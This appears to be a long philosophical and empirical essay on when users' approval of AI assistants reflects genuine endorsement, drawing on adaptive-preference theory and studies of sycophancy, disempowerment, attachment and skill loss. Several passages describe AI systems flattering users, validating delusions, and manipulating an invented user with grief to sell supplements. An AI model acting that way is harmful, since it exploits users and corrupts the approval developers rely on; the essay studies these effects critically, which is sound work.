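*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, Ruan would value it by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what they would have had without it. At critical thresholds, a gain in one respect could not make up for a loss in another, so Alice's contentment, for example, could not offset serious damage to her health.

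Sen declines to list the capabilities that matter, because he thinks people should settle this through public debate. Nussbaum (2003) replies in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a theory of justice has to rank freedoms. The freedom to vote is more important than the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and the freedom to harass women at work is not worth protecting at all. Her list has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Of these, an adviser is best placed to strengthen or weaken practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on one's plans.

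Nussbaum uses the list to decide which preferences should count when a society chooses its basic principles. If habit has led someone not to want an item on the list, that preference doesn't count, but an equally habitual desire for the item does. So Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay is no reason to keep paying her less. Nussbaum doesn't object to adaptation in general. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off, and nobody is entitled to fly.

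She supports the list partly with evidence about what people want after their lives improve. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum observes that women who gain literacy or better health don't want to go back. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether someone was educated or successfully manipulated, since the converted Bob doesn't want to go back either. Nussbaum gives desire only a supporting role in justifying her list.

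### A definition that can be tested

The philosopher Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences. Ann Cudd's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Khader's three-clause definition of them.

For Khader, an adaptive preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing. She keeps this idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can agree on it. Accepting too little food would meet the condition, but giving up music for philosophy would not.

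The person must also have formed the preference in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing. Khader avoids saying that the conditions *caused* the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. An evaluator of AI has to ask about cause, since Alice might have formed the same preference in the same conditions without the assistant's help.

The last clause of Khader's definition requires us to believe that people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it critically and experienced better conditions. This clause makes the definition testable. In Enoch's example, a wife prefers to eat last. If she gets enough food, an equal say at home and time to think about her preference, but still prefers to eat last, we have evidence that her preference wasn't adaptive in Khader's sense.

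LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes a second version from later in the book, whose last clause says we don't think the person would have formed the preference in good conditions. The two versions can give different results. A man who grew up in a town with no competent doctor may distrust medicine for life, however good his later care is. He wouldn't have formed that attitude in a better town, but nobody can now persuade him out of it. An evaluator can test the first version, but the second, much like the no-AI baseline, requires a guess about a past that never happened.

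For Alice, the test might be a month with a different assistant that makes a home-cooked meal as easy to get as a burger and gives her accurate information about her health. She would then choose freely between the two. If she kept cooking, that would be evidence that her taste for burgers had depended on the earlier conditions. The evaluator could offer the same month to people who took up fast food without any AI. If they switched just as often, Alice's switch would be only weak evidence of her first assistant's influence.

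"Might be persuaded" is a weak condition, because an evaluator who failed to change Alice's mind could always say that she needed another month. As with any reflection test, he should decide beforehand how long the trial will last and what kinds of persuasion are allowed. Otherwise he might create the new preference himself, as critics suspect feminists do when they try to change what women want.

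### Four conditions for endorsing AI influence

Approving of guidance means judging that it serves one's values better than something else would. A person making that judgement needs an alternative to compare the guidance with, a way to tell whether the guidance is good, and the freedom to reject it if she judges it worse. She may also need an independent check on the assistant. These needs suggest four conditions, though some matter more for her welfare than for whether the approval is authentically hers.

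**Knowledge of real alternatives** is necessary for authenticity. If Alice believes that her only choices are burgers and a life of constant worry, she may sincerely prefer burgers, but her approval doesn't extend to choosing them over a relaxed diet she has never heard of. She needn't have tried every alternative or be able to list them all, as long as she knows about the ones most likely to change her mind. Whether good alternatives exist matters more for how well off she is than for her authenticity, because she can be worse off for lacking them while still judging her situation accurately.

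**The ability to refuse or leave at a bearable cost** is not necessary for authenticity. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with a person he longs to see. He wakes up and gladly stays. He can't leave, but the lock isn't why he stays. Freedom to leave is still good evidence of authenticity, as Elster argued. If someone wants to do something and is free not to, necessity can't have shaped the want. This inference holds only if the person knows she is free, since a prisoner who doesn't realise the door is open may still adapt to the room.

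The difficulty of leaving an assistant can also influence whether a person approves of it. Alice might find it hard to leave because the assistant holds two years of her medical notes in a form that no other service can read, or because she has grown attached to it. If the pain of leaving is why she tells herself that the assistant is good, she has adapted her preference to her situation, as the fox did. If she likes it for other reasons, the difficulty of leaving mainly threatens her welfare, because it will keep her there if the assistant gets worse.

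Authentic endorsement requires **enough skill to judge the guidance**, although the skill can be indirect. Most patients can't assess a surgical technique, but they can ask about a surgeon's results and notice whether they recover. A patient who can assess neither the operation nor the surgeon may still express her values by saying she wants to be well. Her approval of *this* surgeon doesn't add much, because she would have approved of a bad one too.

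**Other sources of advice** matter mostly because they protect the other conditions. A hermit who has thought carefully about his life can endorse it without consulting anyone. But someone who depends on an assistant to tell her which alternatives exist, and whether its own advice is sound, can't discover its mistakes by asking it again. Her approval has authority only if she has access to an independent source, even if she rarely consults it. A user who can check the advice herself still benefits from having a doctor or a well-informed friend, but her approval can be authentic without one.

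### Learning less with an AI's help

Research on skill suggests that the ability to judge guidance may be especially easy to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz on the library, the developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment. The AI group didn't finish the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Developers also need this skill to notice mistakes in an AI's code.

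The experiment had only 26 people in each group and tested them straight after the task. A critic cited by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that it shows what happens when people learn something new with AI, not how AI affects programmers in general. How people use AI may also matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that participants who engaged with the material learned more than those who delegated the work. But participants chose how to work, so those who engaged may simply have been keener to learn.

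Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects in randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People got better results with the AI, but when they later worked alone, they did worse and were more likely to give up. The review reports a performance drop of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. If people also give up sooner on checking advice, they could lose the habit of judging an assistant while they are still able to do it.

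AI assistance doesn't always have this effect. The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those with earlier access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

These experiments mostly concern people who failed to learn something. Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. After some clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and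 that other measures of performance didn't fall significantly.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling more strictly. A person is deskilled if, after assistance is withdrawn, she makes worse decisions than she would have made if she had never received it. Comparing doctors' performance with their own past performance doesn't establish this, since it might have changed anyway.

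An evaluator also can't infer a user's skill from how well she does with the assistant. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better while using AI than they did alone afterwards. When working alone, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

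### When a lost skill undermines endorsement

A sailor who has used satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to find her position from the stars. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to worry about losing a skill: the technology might fail, and exercising the skill might be valuable in itself. Either could give the sailor reason to regret the loss. But neither casts doubt on her approval of satellite navigation, because she can still check its reading against the coastline and will notice if she arrives at the wrong harbour.

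Losing the ability to judge advice is different, because it affects the approval directly. If Alice can no longer recognise bad advice about food, she will approve of good and bad advice alike, and an evaluator can't tell from her approval which she received. Unlike the sailor, who knows that she can't read the stars, Alice may not notice her loss, because she may be relying on her faded judgement to decide whether it is still sound.

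The kind of loss depends on what other checks the person has. If someone sends the sailor false satellite signals in the middle of an ocean, the stars may be her only way of detecting the deception. But forgetting how to cook wouldn't stop Alice from judging her assistant's advice, as long as she can still see a doctor and notice how she feels. It would make one of her alternatives less real, though, because recipes are little use to her if she can't follow them.

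People can also approve of an assistant while they have the skill to judge it, and later let that skill lapse. Their approval still counts in favour of the version they judged, but it counts for less once the developer retrains the assistant, and they may not be able to judge the new version.

### Whether the conditions are paternalistic

Alice might say that she never asked anyone to look after her skills. Nussbaum's general answer to such complaints is that governments should aim at capability and leave functioning to the individual. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) claims only that this avoids paternalism to some extent. Elsewhere she gives the example of the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support everyone's right to vote. Similarly, the condition about leaving requires that Alice *could* leave her assistant, not that she does.

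The answer is less convincing for skills, because people lose skills they don't use. An assistant could keep Alice able to judge its advice by refusing to help until she had practised, but that would impose a functioning on her. Liu complains that current systems give instant, complete answers and almost never refuse, and wants developers to support long-term competence as well. Developers could do that without overriding anyone, for example by having an assistant offer a hint first and the full answer on request, and tell users which abilities they are likely to lose.

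How an evaluator uses the verdict also matters. If he decides that Alice's approval is weak evidence that the assistant serves her well, he only stops the developer from citing it as proof. She can keep using the assistant exactly as before.

#### Terlazzo's two kinds of respect

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that states owe their citizens more than the freedom to choose. She says they owe both *primary recognition respect*, which means letting people live by their own convictions, and *secondary recognition respect*, which means also treating them as authorities on their own good. A perfectionist theory, which fixes what is good for people regardless of what they think, can provide the first without the second. A state that adopted such a theory might let a woman live as she chose while officially holding that she was wrong about what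 makes a life human.

Terlazzo's argument depends on Nussbaum's idea of *internal* capability, the part of a capability that lies within the person. Reading, for example, requires literacy as well as books. Terlazzo points out that for some items on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the internal part seems to include valuing the thing. A person brought up to think only of herself can't really show concern for others, however many people surround her. But if having a capability requires valuing it, anyone who grew up deprived and rejects an item on the list lacks that capability. Her preference then remains adaptive unless she changes her mind, however carefully she reconsiders it, while a privileged person with the same opinion may count as an authority on her own good.

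An evaluator could set the same trap for Alice. If he says that she can't really choose a healthy diet because she no longer sees the point of one, he won't accept her preference as genuine, however much she reflects on it, unless she goes back to eating vegetables. To avoid this, he should ask whether she could eat well if she wanted to, and ask separately why she doesn't want to.

Terlazzo suggests calling a preference adaptive when the person would be very unlikely to want it if she reflected on it carefully in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's would then identify likely obstacles to reflection, without implying that someone who reflects and still disagrees is mistaken. The four conditions fit this proposal fairly well, because they concern what people need in order to judge guidance, not what people should conclude.

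The four conditions aren't completely neutral, however. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that even Sen's procedure of open scrutiny, which Sen intends to be neutral about what people value, can't avoid perfectionist assumptions. The conditions likewise assume that being able to judge for oneself is worthwhile. That assumption is hard to give up if approval is to be evidence of anything, but some people reject it for themselves.

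#### Difference and deprivation

Khader warns that outsiders who look for adaptive preferences tend to make three mistakes. One is to confuse a choice made under bad conditions with a preference. An evaluator might do this with an employee who uses an AI scheduling tool only because her manager insists. Another is to overlook trade-offs. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband, because she depends on him for income and physical safety. A programmer who lets an AI write code she doesn't understand may also be making a trade-off, though with far less at stake. She may know that she is learning nothing but need the money for rent.

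The mistake most likely to affect judgements about AI is confusing difference with deprivation, or failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. Evaluators who pride themselves on their independence may see any reliance on an assistant as a loss. But a blind man whose AI assistant reads his letters aloud may previously have had to ask a neighbour to read them. He depends on the software, but he can now do more than before, and in private. An evaluator who counted only the tasks he couldn't do without AI would wrongly conclude that he had become less capable.

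Khader's remedy is to deliberate with the people concerned about what flourishing means to them, which would probably have corrected that error quickly. She admits that her view has difficulty with people who still don't want to flourish after such a discussion.

#### Choosing to depend

A woman who enters a religious order may vow obedience for life. She gives up much of her freedom to refuse guidance, and over time she may lose touch with other sources of advice. It would be disrespectful, and probably false, to say that she can't endorse her way of life.

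Her case is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because she can meet the conditions when she makes the choice. Catholic orders, for instance, require a period as a novice and then several years of temporary vows before permanent ones. By then she has known another life, lived under the rule, and had opportunities to leave. Her authority over her later life comes largely from the decision to take permanent vows. If she says after thirty years that she is content, we can believe her, but her contentment is weaker evidence about the order than her choice was.

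Someone could choose to depend on an AI in the same spirit. A widower who hates managing money might compare several assistants, test one for a year, and then hand over his finances for good, knowing that he will forget how to manage them himself. His choice deserves respect, and it can count as endorsement of the arrangement he examined. But a company can change an assistant overnight, whereas an order's rule may be public and change little in a lifetime. His endorsement wouldn't cover a new version that steered him towards the company's investments. He would need protection that doesn't rely on the skill he gave up, such as an accountant who checks the records once a year.

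Choosing dependence for oneself also differs from recommending it to everyone. Nussbaum describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed compulsory veiling in Pakistan when a political lobby asked her to support it. The widower could likewise, without contradicting himself, oppose an assistant that made all its users hand over their finances.

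### Alice, and a user who loses nothing

On the published facts, healthy food remains available to Alice, and nothing suggests that she couldn't stop using the assistant. Whether she meets the other conditions depends on how the assistant soothed her. Suppose it told her every evening that doctors exaggerate, and stopped suggesting recipes. She still has a doctor's phone number, but she has learned to discount whatever the doctor says. If asked in a survey whether she has someone else to consult, she would answer yes, although she no longer has an adviser she would listen to. She may also have forgotten that a moderate diet once seemed possible.

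If her assistant had instead told her the truth about normal blood tests and encouraged her to check with her doctor, she could meet all four conditions and still eat burgers, since the conditions don't require her to return to her diet.

Martin, a dietitian, uses the same assistant. He knows the alternatives better than it does, could replace it in an afternoon, and has lunch every day with colleagues who would tell him if its advice was poor. His father recently died of heart disease. The assistant has learned that mentioning the death makes Martin anxious to act, so it brings up his father whenever it recommends an expensive supplement. Martin buys the supplement, feels that he is honouring his father, and gives the assistant five stars.

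Martin has every capability the conditions require, yet the assistant has still manipulated him. His expertise would let him see through the recommendation if he examined it, but the manipulation works by making him feel there is nothing to examine. The autocomplete experiments showed a similar effect on a smaller scale: people's opinions shifted even though they could reject every suggestion.

His capabilities do make the damage easier to repair. If a colleague asks why he is taking the supplement, he knows enough to reconsider and can easily stop, while a user who had lost her skills and her other advisers might be unable to do either. But until someone asks, his approval is no more his own than hers is, and an evaluator who checked only what he was able to do would find no fault with the assistant.

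## What studies of AI users have measured

Alice and Martin are invented, so their stories can't show how often an AI shapes the approval it receives. Researchers have looked for signs of this among real users in two main ways. Some analyse large numbers of ordinary conversations, which show what people do with an assistant but not what they would have done without it. Others randomly assign people to different AI systems. These experiments can establish that a system caused a change, but they usually cover only a single session or a few weeks. Influence that builds up over months of private use, as it did with Alice, is hard to detect by either method.

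### Three kinds of distortion in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people *situationally disempowered*, meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest he cares about. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him without his noticing into putting economic needs above the forest, or misstate his position when he asks it to write his comment to the planners.

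A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale that runs from "none" through three levels of severity. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about their own health, but harms the patient only by using that position badly. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that the conversation harmed anyone.

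| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI flatters the user or leaves a small error uncorrected | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or presents invented information as fact |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly has the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
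| Actions | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across several areas of life |

Alice's conversations could fall almost anywhere on this scale. If the assistant told her every evening, without evidence, that doctors exaggerate, the conversations would probably score at least "moderate" for beliefs. If she kept asking whether it was wrong to give up her diet and accepted whatever the assistant answered, the conversation would count under value judgements. But if the assistant only put the burger place at the top of the list and let her reorder with one tap, the transcript would contain little to rate.

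Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and kept the other 110,233, about 7 per cent of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for the three distortions and for four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. To check Opus, a person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 per cent. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a rater who always answered "mild" would do so in every case except "severe". In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against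 treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential to distort beliefs.

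The overall rates are low partly because so much use is technical. About 40 per cent of conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each for health and wellness and for society and culture. Someone like Alice, who consults an assistant about her health, is in one of the riskier groups.

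In most of the flagged conversations, users asked for the kind of response they received. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements nearly always contained requests for a verdict, such as "am I wrong", and users rarely pushed back on the answer. Where the risk was to users' beliefs, the AI more often validated what the user already suspected than invented something new, and the user then built on that validation. This makes it harder to judge how the resulting attitudes formed. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can defer to others without being disempowered. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may be right to believe the answer, but her belief is suspect if the assistant would have agreed with her whatever he was like.

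The definition of disempowerment also takes the person's values as given. If the assistant has changed how much Alice cares about her health, her judgement that the burgers are fine may be true to her present values. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deep principles that each person has to discover for herself, but that doesn't settle which values are hers after a year of influence. Beth's dean had her values replaced, yet her judgements would not count as inauthentic if we measured them against her new values.

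### Changed values without regret

Sharma and colleagues also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that the potential for disempowerment had become real. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the random sample, and of actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI validated, and then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". They found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

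The search does not show that assistants rarely distort people's values, because for value judgements it relied on markers such as regret and resentment. Someone whose values an assistant has successfully changed feels neither, because she judges the outcome by her new values. Alice is content and Bob is grateful for his conspiracy theories, so the classifier would miss both. The classifier could find only people whose values had changed too little, or too briefly, to stop them objecting.

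A short calculation shows how little the zero tells us. When a search finds no cases among $n$ conversations, the true rate of cases it could have detected is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about $3/n$. Here that is one in 500,000. But if only a fraction $d$ of the people whose value judgements were distorted would reveal it in the same conversation, the limit on the rate of distortion is

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

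If one such person in 10,000 would reveal it, the limit is 2 per cent of all conversations, which is too high to be reassuring. For people who have fully adapted, $d$ is close to zero and the search sets no useful limit. These limits also assume that the classifier catches every visible case. Sharma and colleagues found no real examples on which to check the version that looked for distorted value judgements. They say that finding nothing isn't evidence of absence, since people may regret something without telling the AI, or notice only years later.

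Distorted beliefs are easier to detect because evaluators can check them against an outside standard, while no comparable standard exists for how much Alice ought to care about her diet. An evaluator can see that a user has acted on a false belief even if the user is delighted with it, and most of the users who had adopted such beliefs still held them.

### How users rated risky conversations

To find out whether people like these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People choose which conversations to rate, so this set isn't representative, and its rates of distortion can't be compared directly with those in the random sample. Moderate or severe potential became more common in the set over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New models, a changing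 group of raters and growing trust in AI could all have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline. A developer who trained on these ratings could therefore reward such conversations. The comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so the many technical conversations in the baseline don't explain it. They also say it may reflect a robust human desire to defer. If so, some of this approval could be endorsement from people who wanted a firm answer and would still want one on reflection.

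Users approved of conversations with actualised distortion of beliefs more often than the baseline, but they approved of those with actualised distortion of actions or value judgements much less often. (The classifier evidently did flag some value cases in this set.) Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to users' regret, which was often what marked a case as actualised. Someone who has just complained that she should have trusted her intuition is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore don't show that people dislike having their values distorted, since people who were happy with the change would not have been counted.

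Developers rarely train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They more often use a preference model, which can also reward honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would correct the problem. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the AI to make a moral decision for them. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to elicit one, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model select the reply it scored highest from increasingly large groups.

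The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the preference model was given more replies to choose from, which suggests that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly disfavoured them. The raw ratings were more favourable to these replies than the preference model was, but training an assistant with that model would do little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial, and the Opus-based grader sometimes classified replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could have hidden a modest preference either way.

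### Flattery, tested by experiment

Ordinary conversations can't show whether flattery makes people approve of an assistant, because people who want flattery may also be easier to please. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore chose at random who was flattered. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI response that either sided with that person or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

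After the live chats, people the AI had supported rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the differences were about 2 and 1.5 points. People in both experiments also rated the supportive AI's responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also reported that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

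These are the clearest results on how an AI can make people approve of it. The content of the advice was assigned at random, so the higher ratings can't have come from people who already liked the AI. Participants often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI criticised them. So an evaluator would have learned very little by asking them whether the advice was unbiased.

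The comparison group limits what the experiments show about flattery. The live chats compared a supportive AI with one instructed to find fault, rather than with a neutral adviser or no adviser. The one-point difference could mean that support made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or some of each. We also don't know who was right in the participants' real conflicts, and anyone the AI wrongly blamed would have had good reason to rate it poorly.

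The researchers took every measurement in the same session. At the end, they told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of them. Asking for the ratings again at that point would have been a small test of counterfactual reflection. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but the experiments didn't test this. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings didn't reduce the effect on people's opinions, which gives some reason to doubt it.

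### A month with a friendlier AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer to test the effects of an AI that behaves as if it were seeking a relationship. Such an AI jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows interest in the user as a friend would. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 UK adults had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

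Telling an AI to be friendly gives researchers only rough control, and a user can ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, while it was running. They trained a *steering vector*, a direction in that activity which corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added a chosen amount of it:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

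Here $h$ is the model's internal activity, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual, at $+1$ it is at its warmest, and at $-1$ it is cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the dose worked as intended and did not make the model less coherent.

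In the first session, people found relationship-seeking AI ($\lambda$ above zero) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding AI ($\lambda$ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the formal ones more so. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout. Moderately relationship-seeking AI was the most appealing, and the warmest version put some people off.

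Attachment developed differently. Kirk and colleagues measured what they call separation distress by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, faster for the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness of finishing something. Over the same month, people felt less and less that the AI understood them, but those who had used relationship-seeking AI ended up about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers.

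Relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood just after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. On standard questionnaires, its effect on emotional health was zero to two decimal places, and its effect on social health was too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

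A developer who asked for ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly AI a month later. Waiting for later ratings wouldn't reverse the developer's choice, since the friendly versions were still slightly ahead at the end. But the AI people had been assigned influenced how much companionship they wanted from AI afterwards, so asking them then which kind to build would partly measure the effect of that assignment.

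#### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something, which means enjoying it, and *wanting* it, which means being motivated to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. The researchers took separation distress as a sign of wanting, and engagement and likeability as signs of liking, then sorted participants by how their answers changed. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell. Relationship-seeking AI produced this pattern in about one more person in every 23 than relationship-avoiding AI did. Among people who also discussed personal matters, the difference was about one in 11.

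This is a warning sign because the usual reasons for wanting something are missing. If people enjoy an assistant less, feel less understood by it, find it no more helpful and are no healthier, an evaluator has to find another explanation for why they keep using it. Habit and fear of loss are likely ones, and most people would not give either as a reason for approving of an assistant.

But wanting and liking are both first-order attitudes, whereas endorsement depends on a person's values. A woman may want to visit her ailing father more often even as the visits become more painful, and she would be ashamed to feel otherwise. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They worry about the AI because participants' sense of being understood faded too. A user could still value the conversations for another reason, perhaps because they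 help her put her troubles into words. To find out whether a participant was more like Frankfurt's willing addict or his unwilling one, researchers would have to ask what she thought of her own wish to keep talking.

Wanting and liking rose together for 45 per cent of participants, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call aligned engagement. This pattern doesn't prove endorsement either. Alice and Bob would both fit it, since each came to want what the AI provided and to enjoy it. Looking for people who want an AI more but like it less would find some who are stuck in a habit, but would miss anyone whose tastes the AI had changed completely.

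### Following an AI's advice

An assistant can influence someone's life more directly through advice than through attachment. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, whose conversations also contained suggestions.

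People followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent reported following it. This shows that they accepted the advice, which may have been reasonable. A second model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so participants had little bad advice to reject. The study therefore can't show whether they would have told good advice from bad, which they would need to be able to do for their approval to count as genuine endorsement.

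Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of suggestions about a hobby. People who act on suggestions may simply have been ready to change something, or may like to give researchers encouraging answers. If Alice's assistant pointed out that users who took its advice felt better afterwards, that would be weak evidence that the advice was good.

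Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. In a later Google DeepMind study of personalisation, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the AI remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire; and for the control group, it had no personal information.

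Most of the changes over the five days occurred in every group. People felt closer to the AI, thought it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. They also became more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots. Personalisation had no effect on how close people felt, and at first it made them less willing to take advice. Repeated use can therefore change attitudes to an AI even when the AI knows nothing about the user. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster among those whose AI remembered them than in the control group, but they didn't seem to notice, since they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate.

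The study also found that after five days, the control group and the group whose AI remembered them were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. The group with questionnaire profiles didn't show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI given a profile of its user feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. That is a guess, and five days of discussing difficult relationships might make people less comfortable asking friends even without an AI. If the decline is real and lasts, it matters for capability, because friends are of little use as an independent check if someone no longer feels able to ask them.

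Personalisation made no difference to how much participants regretted what they had shared or decided. But they answered the question about regret before learning in the debriefing which kind of AI they had used, and the study ended that day. Akbulut and colleagues mention reflective endorsement only as a guide for designers, who could let people review the information an AI has about them and delete anything they no longer want it to have.

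### What the comparisons leave out

Everyone in these five studies used an AI. That design suits someone deciding which version to build, but it leaves open whether any version was better than no AI. If friendly and formal AI had harmed people's emotional health equally, Kirk and colleagues would still have found no difference between them. Their single-conversation group comes closest to a no-AI baseline, but its members still talked to an AI once, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

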